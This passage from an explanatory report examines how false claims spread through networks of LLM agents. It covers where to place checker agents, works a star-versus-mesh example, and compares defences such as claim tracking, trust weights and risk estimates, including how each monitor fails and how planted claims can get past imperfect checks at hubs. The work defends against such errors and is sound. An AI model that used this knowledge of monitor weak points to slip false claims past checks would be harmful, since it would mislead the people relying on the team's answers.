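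*How Much Does Correctness Cost?* (Itkin, 2026) studies where to place checkers, agents that always state the truth, in a larger network of 25 small Qwen3-1.7B agents with a few highly connected hubs. Six agents always defended a falsehood, and the rest tended to copy the majority of their neighbors. When the checkers held the best-connected positions, about 1.7 were enough for the truth to win half the time, compared with about seven when they were placed at random.

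The theory behind this result counts connections as well as checkers. The truth prevails if

Σ dᵢ(2qᵢ − 1) over the checkers > Σ dⱼ(2qⱼ − 1) over the false agents,

where d is an agent's number of neighbors and q is the probability that it sticks to its side. A perfect checker with ten neighbors contributes 10, one that is right 75 percent of the time contributes 5, and one that guesses contributes nothing. In a fully connected network, everyone has the same number of neighbors, so only the number and reliability of the checkers matter.

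The formula does not hold when one unreliable checker dominates what the other agents read, because the whole group then follows it whenever it is wrong. A mediocre checker can therefore be more dangerous at a hub than elsewhere.

The number of checkers needed also depends on whether the other agents already believe the falsehood. For a sparse network where each agent has five neighbors, Itkin calculates that preventing a falsehood from taking hold requires slightly more checkers than false agents. Once the other agents believe it, dislodging it requires checkers to make up about 28 to 32 percent of all agents.

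The advantage of hubs depended on agents copying each other. When all the agents had full evidence, they relied on it, so placement no longer mattered. Giving the analyst the chart may be simpler than finding the best place for a checker.

### Two checks on six agents

Suppose a developer can check the output of only two agents per round, including any final answer those agents write. To show the limits of each choice of agents, assume the checks never fail and agents believe everything they read.

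In a star, agent 1 is the hub and writes the final answer, and agent 2 reads the chart. The best placement is one check on agent 1 and one on agent 2. A false claim by either then stays with its author, and a false claim by any of the other four agents can reach the hub but goes no further. If both checks are on outer agents instead, a false claim by the hub or by an unchecked outer agent can reach everyone.

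In a mesh, every position is equivalent, so the developer can only choose which agents to check by their jobs. Checking the chart reader and the agent that writes the final answer would stop the chart reader's errors and protect the answer. But a false claim by any of the other four agents would still reach the whole team in one round.

| Placement of the two checks | False claim starts at a checked agent | False claim starts elsewhere | Average reach over all six starting points |
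|---|---|---|---|
| Star: hub and one outer agent | 1 agent | 2 agents | 1.7 agents |
| Star: two outer agents | 1 agent | 6 agents | 4.3 agents |
| Mesh: any two agents | 1 agent | 6 agents | 4.3 agents |

Two checks can contain errors in the star only because one of them is at the hub. In the mesh, all six agents would need a check for comparable protection.

Real checks make mistakes, and those mistakes matter more at the hub. If a check misses 20 percent of false claims, independently each time, a false claim that the hub repeats for three rounds has a 49 percent chance of getting through at least once. If a check at the hub wrongly rejects a true claim, none of the five outer agents receive it, whereas in the mesh they could still get it from another agent.

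### Comparing the remedies

The costs in the table come from different tasks and use different baselines, so they don't show which remedy is cheapest.

| Remedy | What it needs | What it was tested on | Cost | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim-tracking program (Xie and colleagues) | Control over messages and a source of trusted facts | One planted text claim in three frameworks | 21,227 to 57,610 tokens per successful run, against 12,749 for self-reflection | It confirms a false claim and then rejects true ones |
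| Trust weights, verification and isolation (Jamshidi) | A verifier and several rounds of messages | Six agents on factual questions, with planted claims | 10% more tokens than an undefended team | Verifier errors distort every part, and isolation silences accurate agents |
| Pruned connections (*Discovering Efficient and Explainable Communication Topologies for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*) | A way to identify expendable agents and connections | Accuracy on six benchmarks, not the spread of false claims | 25% fewer tokens at the best setting | It removes an agent or connection that would have supplied a correction |
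| Risk estimates before a run (Lin and colleagues) | Role descriptions, a known structure and labeled earlier runs | Three to seven agents, many with misleading roles | Under one second, plus training | It can't foresee a new error by an agent with a suitable role |
| Checkers at hubs (Itkin) | A known structure with hubs, and reliable checkers | 25 small agents that mostly copied their neighbors | About 2 checkers instead of 7 | A mediocre checker spreads its own errors to the whole group |
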